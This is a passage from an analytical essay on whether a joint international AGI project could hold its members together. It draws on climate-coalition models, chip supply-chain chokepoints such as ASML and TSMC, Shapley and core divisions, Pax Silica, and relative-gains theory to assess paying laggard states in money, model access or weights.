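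The result for CWS is weaker than it looks because one of its six regions is the whole of the rest of the world. A pair that includes this region closes 77% of the gap, while the best internally or externally stable pair without it closes only 21%. For the 77% result to hold, more than a hundred governments would have to act as one.

Transfers barely help in RICE, which has the lowest estimates of climate damage among the five models. Full cooperation reduces the damage in 2100 only from 1.6% of economic output to 1.5%. The five models are broadly similar on which regions can cut emissions cheaply but differ on which would suffer most from warming. This explains much of why they differ on which groups are stable.

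In MICA, STACO and CWS, the regions that pay are usually those with the most to lose from warming. They gain so much from the agreement that they can afford to compensate the others. WITCH and RICE show no significant pattern of this kind.

Inequality can also make a large group easier to hold together. Early theorists assumed identical countries and found that only two to four would sign an agreement. Lessmann and colleagues cite later work in which countries differ in their costs and benefits. In that work, larger groups can hold together if the countries that gain most pay the rest, a trade that identical countries cannot make. For AGI, this suggests that a wide gap between leader and laggards need not be an obstacle if the state that gains most is willing to pay.

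### Fair shares can break up a group

Climate negotiators usually argue over principles of fairness, not over what each member would get by leaving. Lessmann and colleagues tested several of these principles by using them to divide each group's emission permits among its members. Members could then sell spare permits to one another, which moved money between them. Equal shares per head gave permits in proportion to population. Grandfathering gave more to members that had emitted more in the past, and historic responsibility gave them less. Ability to pay gave more to poorer regions.

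| Internally stable groups | MICA | STACO | CWS | WITCH | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 54 | 23 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal per head | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grandfathering | 6 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Historic responsibility | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ability to pay | 4 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The rules reduced the number of stable groups in 17 of the 20 cases and raised it in only one, grandfathering in CWS. They often took money from regions that needed to receive it. Under equal shares per head, the money moved in the right direction for only 21% to 56% of members, depending on the model. Even transfers in the right direction were often far too large. Under historic responsibility in CWS, the direction was right for 85% of members, but transfers averaged about $58 trillion, when about $8 trillion would have been enough to keep the groups together.

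Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix (2008), in *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory*, used an earlier version of STACO and a different method. They gave each member what it would have had with no cooperation, then divided the group's gain equally or by population, ability to pay or GDP. Because this baseline was not what each member would get by leaving, the weights did affect which groups were stable. When only one group could form and anyone could join it, dividing by GDP did best. It stabilised a coalition of the European Union and China that closed about 24% of the welfare gap, compared with about 6% when dividing by population. The GDP rule gave most of the gain to rich regions but still sent modest sums to poorer ones. The other rules sent such large sums that they reversed the imbalance.

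*Stability of international climate coalitions* (Nagashima, Dellink and colleagues, 2009) also used a model with twelve regions. No group was stable under grandfathered permits. Dividing the surplus in proportion to what each member would receive outside the group stabilised larger groups that included the United States and China, but no scheme could stabilise an agreement of all twelve regions.

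Finus and colleagues accept that these models leave out the value governments place on fairness itself, and mention simple theoretical models in which a concern for fairness makes larger agreements possible. The Eyckmans–Finus rule also leaves room for fairness, since members can share whatever remains after the leaving payoffs on any principle they like. In the rivalry version, they would have 43 left to share. If they instead divided the whole 100 equally, the leader would get 33.3 and would leave, since leaving would give it 50.

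### When the members' own money is not enough

Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues (2011), in *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, used WITCH to study the large groups of regions that could keep greenhouse gases near the levels under discussion at the time. They assumed high climate damage and gave almost equal weight to present and future generations, with a discount rate of 0.1% a year. Under these assumptions, an agreement among all twelve regions would create a surplus of $477 trillion by 2100, but the regions' gains from leaving would total $680 trillion, so the agreement was not even potentially internally stable. Without sub-Saharan Africa, it fell short by only 2% of its gain. Most of the smaller groups they tested could hold together, but emissions would be higher.

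With a discount rate of 3%, the result reversed, and transfers could hold all twelve regions together. The surplus fell to $133 trillion, but the gains from leaving fell further, to $35 trillion. Larger stakes had increased the incentive to free-ride more than the benefit of cooperating. The huge gains from AGI may therefore not be enough by themselves to hold a project together. Small stakes don't guarantee success either, as the poor result in RICE shows.

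Some of the money could come from outside the surplus. Bosetti and colleagues calculated that if the industrialised regions accepted a loss of 3% of their consumption over the century, they could pay every other region enough to stay, even at the low discount rate. *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus, 2005) also combined the members' own money with outside funds, and found that transfers might bring almost all countries into a treaty. Describing the published version, Eyckmans and Finus say that their own rule could stabilise groups of at most four of the six regions, so the outside funds probably account for much of the difference. In the spillover version of the three-state example, the leader could make up the shortfall by accepting 55 instead of 60. It might do so if it cared about the other states' safety,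 or thought that a project without them would be dangerous.

A project can also reduce what its members would get by leaving. In the spillover version, if each of the three states had to pay 2 to withdraw, their payoffs from leaving would total 99, which the project's worth of 100 would cover. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models countries that join or leave a climate agreement one at a time until none wants to move. It finds that a cost of leaving can make the final group larger, and it divides the group's gains according to what each country added at each step of the group's formation. An exit charge works only as well as it is enforced, however. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol after signing it, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement.

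Another method is to give members benefits that outsiders cannot have. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares two policies in a model: giving members shared technology, lower tariffs and joint investment, or imposing sanctions on outsiders. The policies sustained groups of similar size, but the benefits produced higher total payoffs and the sanctions produced deeper emissions cuts. Keeping every region in required a higher rate for sanctions than for benefits. In the spillover version, members-only benefits worth 5 would close the gap and make the states richer. A penalty of about 1.7 on any state that left would also close it, but would not add to what they share.

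*The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany 2024) looks for the best climate club when countries can leave alone or in groups. Members pay a common carbon tax and put a tariff on goods from outside, which provides much of the incentive to belong. The best club includes every country except Russia and some other former Soviet states, with a tax of $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and a 50% tariff. The best tax would be $150 if no country could leave, but at that rate several countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa would stay out whatever the tariff. Adding transfers to poorer countries and special tariffs on fossil fuels makes it possible to include every country at $150.

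This result is much more hopeful than the early theory's, but it depends on members being able to hurt outsiders. The baseline assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. If they do, countries have more reason to leave a club with a high tax, though a large enough club can still force the rest to join by threatening a trade war. An AGI project could try the same thing by cutting outsiders off from its models, but open-weight models already limit how much that would hurt them.

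### What carries over to AGI

The method also suits a joint AGI project. A project with nine founders needs only ten estimates to test whether transfers could stop any one of them from leaving: the value of the full project, and what each founder would get if it left and the other eight continued. Governments could plausibly make these estimates, unlike those needed for a full partition function. If little value remained after each founder received what it would get by leaving, the project would have little room for error. As under Nash bargaining, though, a government could gain by exaggerating what it would get by leaving.

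The climate numbers do not carry over to an AGI project because they depend on the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. Even among climate models, the largest group that transfers could hold together had two regions in one model and nine in another. An AGI project might also harm outsiders, as in the rivalry version, whereas a climate treaty helps them.

Models of firms that do research together are a closer comparison. Eyckmans and Finus describe two. If outsiders can easily imitate the results, their costs also fall and they gain, as in the spillover version. If they can't, they lose ground to the members, as under rivalry. In both models, adding a firm may lower the group's combined profits, because members share research but still compete for customers, and lower costs make them compete harder. The same could happen to an American and a Japanese company that built AGI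 together and then used it to undercut each other.

All the simulations assume that each region knows its own payoffs and everyone else's, in most cases for more than a century ahead. They also assume that members choose what is best for the group as a whole. Neither is a safe assumption about governments negotiating over a technology nobody has built.

Most of these simulations allow only one group, so a state that leaves has to act alone. A chip state that left an American project might instead join a Chinese one, and its payoff from leaving would depend on what China offered. Finus and colleagues allowed several groups to form at once and gave existing members a vote on newcomers. With gains divided by GDP, the best stable arrangement had four separate groups and closed about a third of the welfare gap, compared with a quarter for the best single group. Their explanation is that regions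 with similar interests find it easier to agree, even if each group does less than a worldwide one would. However, rival AGI projects might race each other, while groups of states with separate climate agreements have no reason to.

Payment is also harder for AGI. Kornek, Lessmann and Tulkens (2014) explain in *Transferable and non transferable utility implementations of coalitional stability* that, of the five models, only CWS and STACO treat welfare as something regions can pass to one another like money. In the other three, members have to transfer consumption year by year, and an extra dollar is worth more to a poor region than to a rich one. All five calculate payments after the regions have chosen their policies, to see whether some division could stop members leaving, so the payments don't affect those choices. If payoffs are money, members could in principle settle up once all the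 gains are in, but a chip state that had prioritized the project's orders for years would take a large risk by waiting that long.

The leaving payoffs may also change while the project is running. In the model by Cai and colleagues, the stable group shrinks as the world warms, because staying outside becomes more attractive. The richer regions remain, while the developing ones come and go. An AGI project could change its members' incentives more abruptly. Suppose, in the rivalry version, that the chip state and the partner could each leave with a copy of the finished model worth an extra 25 to each of them. Their leaving payoffs would rise to 30 and 27, the leaving payoffs of all three members would total 107, and transfers that had kept everyone in would no longer be enough. The project would have to prevent members from taking copies, or ensure that staying was still worth more than leaving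 once the model was finished.

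## How much a state with a chip bottleneck can ask for

In the three-state example, the leader is worth 60 alone and 75 with the partner, so it can do a great deal without the chip state, though it would have to buy its chips elsewhere or make do with worse ones. But some stages of the real supply chain have no alternative supplier, and the states that host them might be able to ask for much more than the chip state has received so far.

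### Who hosts the chokepoints

Printing the finest circuits requires lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, from Tom's Hardware, puts ASML's share of the whole lithography market at about 83% and its 2025 shipments at 48 EUV machines. Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China compete with it only in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom*. Germany also has a chokepoint, because the EUV machines use mirrors from Zeiss and a Trumpf laser to power the light source, and ASML has no other supplier for either.

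Taiwan dominates advanced fabrication. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) puts TSMC's share of contract chipmakers' revenue at 70.4% in the last quarter of 2025. The three smaller Taiwanese firms in the top ten bring the share of Taiwan's companies to about 76%, compared with 7% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC of China. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, which measures the market slightly differently, shows TSMC rising from 72% to 75% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. These figures cover cheap chips as well as advanced ones, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production.

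AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Only three companies make it in large quantities. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, had about four fifths of the market in 2025. The third, Micron, is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

Japan's strength is in materials and specialised equipment. Its companies supply about 90% of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. Tokyo Electron makes almost all the machines that apply the coating for EUV, and Lasertec makes the only tools that use EUV light to inspect the masks that carry the circuit pattern.

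The United States has chip bottlenecks too. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with revenue of $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Three of the five are American, as are the main suppliers of chip-design software. If a chip state threatened to cut off the United States, Washington could threaten to cut it off in return.

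### What being indispensable is worth

Suppose that without the chip state, the leader is worth only 20 alone and 35 with the partner, and all other worths stay the same.

| | Leader | Chip state | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, original | 69.2 | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| Shapley value, indispensable chips | 49.2 | 39.2 | 11.7 |
| Nash solution, original | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Nash solution, indispensable chips | 40 | 30 | 30 |
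| Core, original | 65 to 75 | 15 to 25 | 10 |
| Core, indispensable chips | 25 to 75 | 15 to 65 | 10 |

Under the Shapley value, which averages what a state adds over every order of joining, the chip state's share doubles from 20 to 40. The chip state now adds 70 instead of 30 when it joins only the leader, and 65 instead of 25 when it joins last. Both are increases of 40, and one of these cases occurs in half of the possible orders, so the chip state's average rises by 20. The leader's share falls by the same amount.

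Nash bargaining gives the chip state less because it splits the surplus equally. The surplus has grown from 20 to 60 because the leader's fallback is much worse, but the partner, which has no chips, gains as much as the chip state does.

Now that the chip state is indispensable to the leader, the most it can get in the core rises from 25 to 65. The chip state still needs the leader, though, and its minimum stays at 15 because what it and the partner could make without the leader has not changed.

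A supplier's share also depends on whether anyone else offers the same thing. If a leader and one supplier can create a gain together that neither can create alone, the Shapley value gives each of them half. If a second supplier offers an identical product, the two suppliers are like the owners of the left gloves in the earlier example. They undercut each other until the leader gets the whole gain, which is the only division in the core. The Shapley value still gives each supplier a sixth, because it averages over the six orders in which the three could join, and in one of them that supplier joins right after the leader and before the other supplier.

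If the leader needs both suppliers, as a chipmaker needs both a lithography machine and photoresist, undercutting is pointless because neither product can replace the other. Either supplier can eliminate the whole gain by refusing, so the Shapley value gives the leader and each supplier a third of it.

The Dutch, Taiwanese, German and Japanese chokepoints are mostly of this kind, while the three memory makers are closer to rivals. But a shortage can make rivals equally necessary. If the leader wants more memory than any two of them can produce, it needs all three, and none has a reason to cut its price. Shortages are common now. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports continued supply constraints in the advanced processes used to make AI chips. ASML's managers say supply will fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼*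 (2026).

The same reasoning suggests that weaker states do not always gain by uniting. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. Two interchangeable suppliers that merged would raise their combined Shapley share from a third to a half. If the leader needed both suppliers, merging would lower their combined share from two thirds to a half. By this measure, the Netherlands and Taiwan would do better to bargain separately. However, a leader facing several hold-outs might give up on the project, and a single small state might not dare to hold out.

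### Would the threat work?

The calculation assumes that the chip state can reduce the leader's worth from 60 to 20 by refusing to cooperate. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch others or cut them off. The state also needs the laws and institutions to use the hub this way.

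SWIFT, the Belgium-based service through which banks send payment messages, disconnected Iranian banks in 2018 after the United States reimposed sanctions, even though the European Union opposed those sanctions. Washington had more influence over SWIFT than Europe did, although Europe hosted it. A Dutch or Taiwanese threat against the United States could fail for the same reason.

To bargain with a chip bottleneck, a government must be able to direct the firm that controls it. Dutch export licensing lets the government block ASML's most advanced sales, but it does not let ministers choose which customer ASML serves first. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC. Japan has more direct control over JSR, a leading photoresist maker that a state-backed fund bought in 2024. Governments designed export controls mainly to keep technology from adversaries, and a company could challenge a government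 that used them to win a share of an ally's AGI. The Netherlands would also have to deal with the EU, which runs its members' trade policy. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe has less bargaining power, despite hosting ASML, because it lacks a cohesive semiconductor policy.

The supplier may also depend on the leader. ASML makes key parts of its EUV light sources in San Diego at Cymer, which it bought in 2013. MarketsandMarkets' *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Market*, a commercial report, estimates that light sources made up 53.4% of the EUV market by component in 2025. The United States also claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, and in 2020 it used this authority to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military support, as do the Netherlands and Germany through NATO.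 Taiwan seems unlikely to threaten to withhold chips from the country it expects to help defend it. It could more easily ask for a larger share in return for moving factories to America.

How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on the stage of production. If ASML stopped selling machines, chipmakers would keep the ones they had. ASML could do damage sooner by withholding parts and maintenance, which brought in €3.3 billion of its €11.7 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu. Stopping fabrication or memory production would hurt within months, but the leader could keep using the chips it already had for years, so it would mainly lose growth. If its stock of compute were doubling every year, a one-year stoppage would leave it with half of what it had planned.

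A substitute for EUV machines looks years away. ASML's chief executive said in October that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has an interest in that view, and investors are less confident. Rumours in July of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV machines sent equipment makers' shares down sharply. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips.

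TSMC has closer rivals. Intel and Samsung both had chips made with 2-nanometre processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But bringing one such chip to market is much easier than supplying the whole AI industry, and TSMC's market share has grown since then. TSMC's own expansion in the United States may threaten Taiwan's leverage more than these rivals do. The company already makes advanced chips in Arizona and plans to invest $165 billion there. Each new American factory makes the United States less dependent on factories in Taiwan, though it still needs TSMC.

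Suppose the example also includes chip stocks and substitutes, and the project's gains come evenly over ten years. After a cut-off, existing chips keep the leader at its usual level for one year, and it then spends four years at the lower level until a substitute arrives. Over the decade, its solo worth averages 44 instead of 20, and its worth with the partner averages 59 instead of 35. The chip state's Shapley share is then 27.2, which is 8 more than in the original example but 12 less than if the leader could never replace the chips.

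The state making the threat would suffer too. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that only 12% of the machines ASML sold in 2025 went to the United States, against 33% to China, 25% to South Korea and 22% to Taiwan. A Dutch embargo on the United States alone would therefore cost ASML relatively little, but it would also do little harm to American AI, whose chips come mostly from Taiwan. To do serious damage, the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan and South Korea as well, and the three countries together bought 59% of ASML's machines. TSMC stands to lose an even larger share of its revenue, because about three quarters of it comes from North American customers.

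Under the Shapley value, the threat of refusal raises the chip state's share by half of what the leader would lose from a refusal and lowers it by half of what the chip state would lose, provided those losses are the same with or without the partner. If the leader would lose 40 and the chip state 10, the chip state's share would be 34.2, rather than the 39.2 it would get if refusing did it no harm. If both would lose the same amount, the threat would not raise the chip state's share. A leader that can retaliate can therefore reduce what it pays by increasing the chip state's loss.

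### When states have used chokepoints

Under pressure from the United States, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 it began restricting the better DUV machines too. Chinese companies bought what they still could, and their share of ASML's machines reached 41% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC used older machines to make fairly advanced chips for Huawei by 2023, and TrendForce reports that it is narrowing the gap with Samsung in market share. The controls have made it much harder for China to produce the best AI chips in large numbers, but they help the United States most, while ASML loses sales.

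China has used its rare earths more directly. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets, and some carmakers soon had to pause production. In the truce that followed, China agreed to speed up licences and the United States lifted recent restrictions on sales of chip-design software. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Three weeks later, it agreed to suspend them for a year, while the United States cut some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have added many more Chinese companies to its export blacklist.

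China's success is good evidence that a chokepoint can win concessions quickly. But China has the world's second-largest economy and could bear retaliation that would ruin a smaller state. It also used its leverage mainly to get American restrictions removed, while a chip state that wanted a share of AGI would be asking for something new, which the leader might resist more strongly.

The Netherlands had a worse experience with Nexperia, a Dutch company, owned by China's Wingtech, that makes simple, cheap chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared that technology and production would move to China. A Dutch court also suspended the Chinese chief executive. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production.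 In November the Dutch government suspended its order, though the court's measures stayed in force. The government had legal power over the company but could not make a factory in China ship its products.

A failed threat against an ally can weaken a chokepoint, because customers spend money to avoid being threatened again. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. The Korean factories kept running, South Korea paid for domestic alternatives and found other suppliers, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

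### What Pax Silica offers

The United States already has a forum for dealing with chip states, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven founding signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and 25 by August 2026. The Netherlands and Germany joined at a summit in June (*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). The EU has also signed (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and Taiwan takes part.

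Under the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members agree to reduce excessive dependencies, screen investments, protect sensitive technology and act against unfair trade practices. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not promise equity, votes or a share of AI profits. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the United States also asked countries at the June summit to sign a separate statement favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, and 35 did.

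The promise of access looked weak almost immediately, because the short-lived American order against foreign access to Anthropic's models, also issued in June, applied to Pax Silica members too.

The money on offer is small. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, which it hoped would attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this the government had committed or spent. The State Department also proposed up to $50 million for a system to verify sensitive cargo, beginning in Panama, but the public listing put the programme's total funding at $0. By comparison, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that ASML made a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter, an average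 of more than $250 million a week.

On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains, secure industrial hubs and protecting technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation without treaty-like obligations. Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan did not. The signatories also support finding more suppliers for critical goods, which would protect everyone from disruption but gradually make indispensable suppliers replaceable. States that host chokepoints would therefore be helping to reduce their own bargaining power.

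When India joined Pax Silica in February, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, presented it as a way for countries to avoid coercion (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). Others have called it a club whose members could enforce chip chokepoints against outsiders (mentioned in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have also called it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind.

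Pax Silica gives the United States an outside option when it bargains over a joint AGI project. If chip states keep supplying the United States in return for access and modest investment, Washington has little reason to offer them a share of AGI. Forethought's proposal to make several of them founding members, discussed later, would give them much more than they have obtained so far.

### Could they get more?

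The case that a state with a chip bottleneck can ask for a lot rests on how long it would take to build a rival supplier. Taiwan's position dates from investments it made in the early 1980s, and ASML is already discussing orders for 2030 with its customers. Winter-Levy argues that supply chain leverage is valuable in almost every plausible future, and most valuable if AI progress is fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. The United States would then have strong reasons to restrict access to its models, and a country with something the US needed would be harder to exclude.

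Chip states could also use their leverage without cutting off supply. When customers want more machines or chips than a company can make, some have to wait, and a government could encourage its firms to serve the project's members first. This would be cheaper and less hostile than an embargo, and firms might welcome long-term orders backed by several governments. ASML had planned to expand capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028, and Gore-Langton reports that demand is outpacing those plans.

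On the pessimistic view, chip states would lose their leverage by using it against the United States. Washington could retaliate with its own chokepoints, impose tariffs or withdraw military commitments, and each threat to withhold supply would speed up the search for substitutes. TSMC and ASML also have their own interests. They already earn large profits by selling to everyone who may legally buy, and their shareholders would gain little from a government's seat in an AGI project.

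How much a state can ask for depends as much on when AGI arrives as on the state's market share. If AGI were a year or two away, a lithography embargo would come too late, because the leader could use the machines already installed. Taiwan and South Korea would still have leverage, since their factories make the chips and memory the leader would need during that time. If AGI took 15 years, substitutes might appear at every stage of chip production. The Netherlands would therefore have the most leverage if AGI arrived in between, after the installed machines were no longer enough but before anyone could replace ASML.

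AGI could weaken the chip states by helping its owner design new machines and materials. A chip state that expected this would have to ask for something that outlasted its bottleneck. A promise of fair treatment in future negotiations would be worth little if the leader no longer needed the state's chips by then. Equity or a guaranteed right to use the finished system would be safer, if the leader could be trusted to honour it.

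## Paying laggards in AI capability, and the worry about relative gains

The three-state example treats every payment as money. A leader that wanted chips, sites or political support from other states could also pay them in AI, by letting them use its models, lending them compute or giving them a copy of a model's weights. These capability transfers may cost the leader less than cash, and many laggards would prefer them. They can also change how strong each state is in the next negotiation.

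### What a leader can pay with

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists more than twenty things that the United States could offer other governments, from disaster insurance to a place under its nuclear umbrella. The table ranks some of the main kinds of offer by how much they would strengthen the recipient relative to the leader, from least to most. The ranking is rough, because a large enough amount of almost anything shifts power.

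| Payment | Shift in power | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Small, unless the sums are huge | Only by stopping later instalments |
| Monitored access to a model | Small | Yes, within hours |
| Seat on an advisory body | Small | Yes, at some diplomatic cost |
| Compute rented in the leader's data centres | Moderate | Yes, within hours |
| Security guarantee | Moderate | Yes, but other allies would notice |
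| Chips delivered to the recipient | Moderate to large | No, but it can stop selling more |
| Veto over training or release | Large | Only by breaking the agreement |
| Weights of the leader's best model | Large | No |

A leader can also pay in equity or in contracts for the recipient's firms, as earlier joint projects in satellites and aircraft did.

The leader could offer access to its best general model or to a narrow one built for hospitals, and to the current generation or one from a few generations back. It could also filter the answers, limit the speed or monitor every query. Each restriction makes the payment safer for the leader but less useful to the recipient.

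Justen separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it significantly. Aid and monitored access are usually benefit-sharing. Handing over model weights or offensive weapons, or granting a veto over what the leader trains, is power-sharing. Justen admits that the line is blurry, since a very large income that the leader cannot cancel also makes the recipient more powerful.

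The kind of payment a leader has to offer depends on what it asks for. A country that supplies land for a data centre gives up little and may be content with a benefit. A country that closes its own frontier AI programme gives up what would protect it if the deal collapsed. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop its most advanced work, because the United States could later break the agreement and keep the technology for itself. As under Nash's rule, the prospect of payment could also lead states to speed up their programmes before a deal, so that they have more to sell.

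### When a state minds what the others gain

A leader may refuse to share power even if the deal would make it richer. The political scientist Joseph Grieco gave the best-known explanation in 1988. He was answering theorists who thought that states would cooperate if each came out ahead and institutions could catch cheats. Grieco objected that no world government protects states from one another, so each must worry about what its partner will do with its gains. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

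U = V − s(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and s is how much it minds the gap. A state with s = 1 that gains 3 while its partner gains 8 is at −2, so it turns the deal down.

The worry can also take the form of a minimum ratio. Suppose that state 1 will sign only if its gain is at least k₁ times state 2's, and that state 2 will sign only if its gain is at least k₂ times state 1's:

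g₁ ≥ k₁g₂ and g₂ ≥ k₂g₁.

Substituting the second condition into the first gives g₁ ≥ k₁k₂g₁, which a positive gain can satisfy only if k₁k₂ ≤ 1. Any ratio of gains g₁/g₂ from k₁ to 1/k₂ then satisfies both states. If the product is more than 1, a larger surplus doesn't help, because the conditions concern only the ratio. A leader that wants at least twice the laggard's gain can make a deal with a laggard that will accept half of the leader's gain, but not with one that wants at least 60% of it.

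Three states can also make demands that are compatible in pairs but not all together. Suppose the leader wants at least twice the chip state's gain, the chip state wants at least as much as the partner, and the partner wants at least 60% of the leader's gain. Meeting all three demands would require the leader to gain at least 1.2 times what it gains.

Under Grieco's formula, a state accepts any gain of at least s/(1 + s) times the other state's, a fraction that is below 1 however large s is. Two such states can therefore always agree on an equal split, provided they can transfer gains between them. Agreement is harder if the stronger state wants to keep its lead. Grieco thought that states would see a deal as balanced if it roughly preserved their existing balance of capabilities. In the three-state example, the leader's solo worth is six times the chip state's, so it would want six times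 the chip state's gain. If the partner gets 10, the leader gets 77.1 and the chip state gets 12.9. The chip state and the partner would then have 22.9 between them, less than the 25 they can make without the leader.

In every core division, the leader gains at most three times as much as the chip state. The partner gains nothing in any of these divisions, so it would reject them all if it insisted on even a small fraction of the leader's gain.

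Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that Grieco's argument is much weaker when there are more than two states. Suppose a state scores a deal by its own gain minus the average gain of all other states, and a deal gives it 2 and its partner 8. If there are only two states, the deal scores −6 and the state refuses. If there are ten, the eight states outside the deal gain nothing, so the average gain of the others is about 0.9, the deal scores about 1.1, and the state accepts.

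This is reassuring for a project among democracies. If the United States helps Japan, both gain relative to everyone outside the project, and the United States loses little unless the technology leaks from Japan to China. But states do not fear all other states equally, so a project that included both the United States and China would be close to the two-state case, in which Snidal agreed that relative gains could matter a great deal.

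Robert Powell, also in 1991, explained why states might care about relative gains. In his model, they care only about their own payoffs, but a state that gains more in the first round can use its advantage to attack in the second. States turn down unequal deals when the losses from fighting are low enough to make attack a real option, but the same states cooperate when those losses are too high. So the form of a side payment matters, because the recipient can use some payments against the payer much more easily than others.

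The United States has little reason to fear a Dutch attack, whatever it gives the Netherlands. Nuclear weapons make open war with China ruinous, but hacking and sabotage are less risky, and AGI might weaken nuclear deterrence. American officials already think of the best models in military terms. In June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared their capabilities to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

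### Why a model is not like money

AI models do not fit the assumption of transferable utility, under which one state gains whatever another gives up. A leader that grants access to its model still has the model, so it may lose much less than the recipient gains. If it hands over the weights, it may lose more than the recipient gains, because thieves then have another place to steal them from.

Money could make up for these differences if nothing else changed. But giving a laggard a model can also raise what it could get on its own, and therefore what it can demand in the next negotiation.

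In the rivalry version of the three-state example, the partner can get 2 by leaving, and the others will pay it at most 10. Suppose the states divide 100 in each of two rounds and the bargaining always ends halfway between these limits, at 6.

If the leader and the chip state pay in money, they keep 94 in each round. If they pay in round one with a copy of the leader's weights that is worth 6 to the partner, they might lose only 4 in sales and so keep 96. But the partner still has the copy in round two and could now get 8 by leaving, so the halfway payment rises to 9 and the other two keep 91.

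Monitored access might also be worth 6 and cost 4. The partner would lose this access if it left, so its payoff from leaving stays at 2. The table shows all three cases, with money as the payment in round two.

| Payment in round one | Leader and chip state, round one | Leader and chip state, round two | Their total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 94 | 94 | 188 | 12 |
| Model weights | 96 | 91 | 187 | 15 |
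| Monitored access | 96 | 94 | 190 | 12 |

Sharing the weights looks cheaper than paying money at first but costs more over the two rounds. If a copy were worth more than 8 to a partner that left, that partner's payoff from leaving would rise above 10, the point at which the other two would drop it.

A far-sighted leader could charge the partner for the copy of the weights. If the partner took the weights and paid back 2 in round one, the leader and the chip state would end up with 189 and the partner with 13, so all of them could do better than if the partner were paid in money. The partner would have to accept a smaller gain now for a stronger position later, which it should be willing to do if it expects a second round.

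Models also go out of date. If the copy lost more than a third of its value by round two, weights would be a cheaper payment than money even without a charge. Fast progress therefore makes old weights a safer payment, unless the recipient can use them to speed up its own research. A leader would also lose little bargaining power by sharing a model no better than the best open-weight ones, since the laggard could download one of those anyway, but the laggard would not give much in return.

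### What leaders have offered so far

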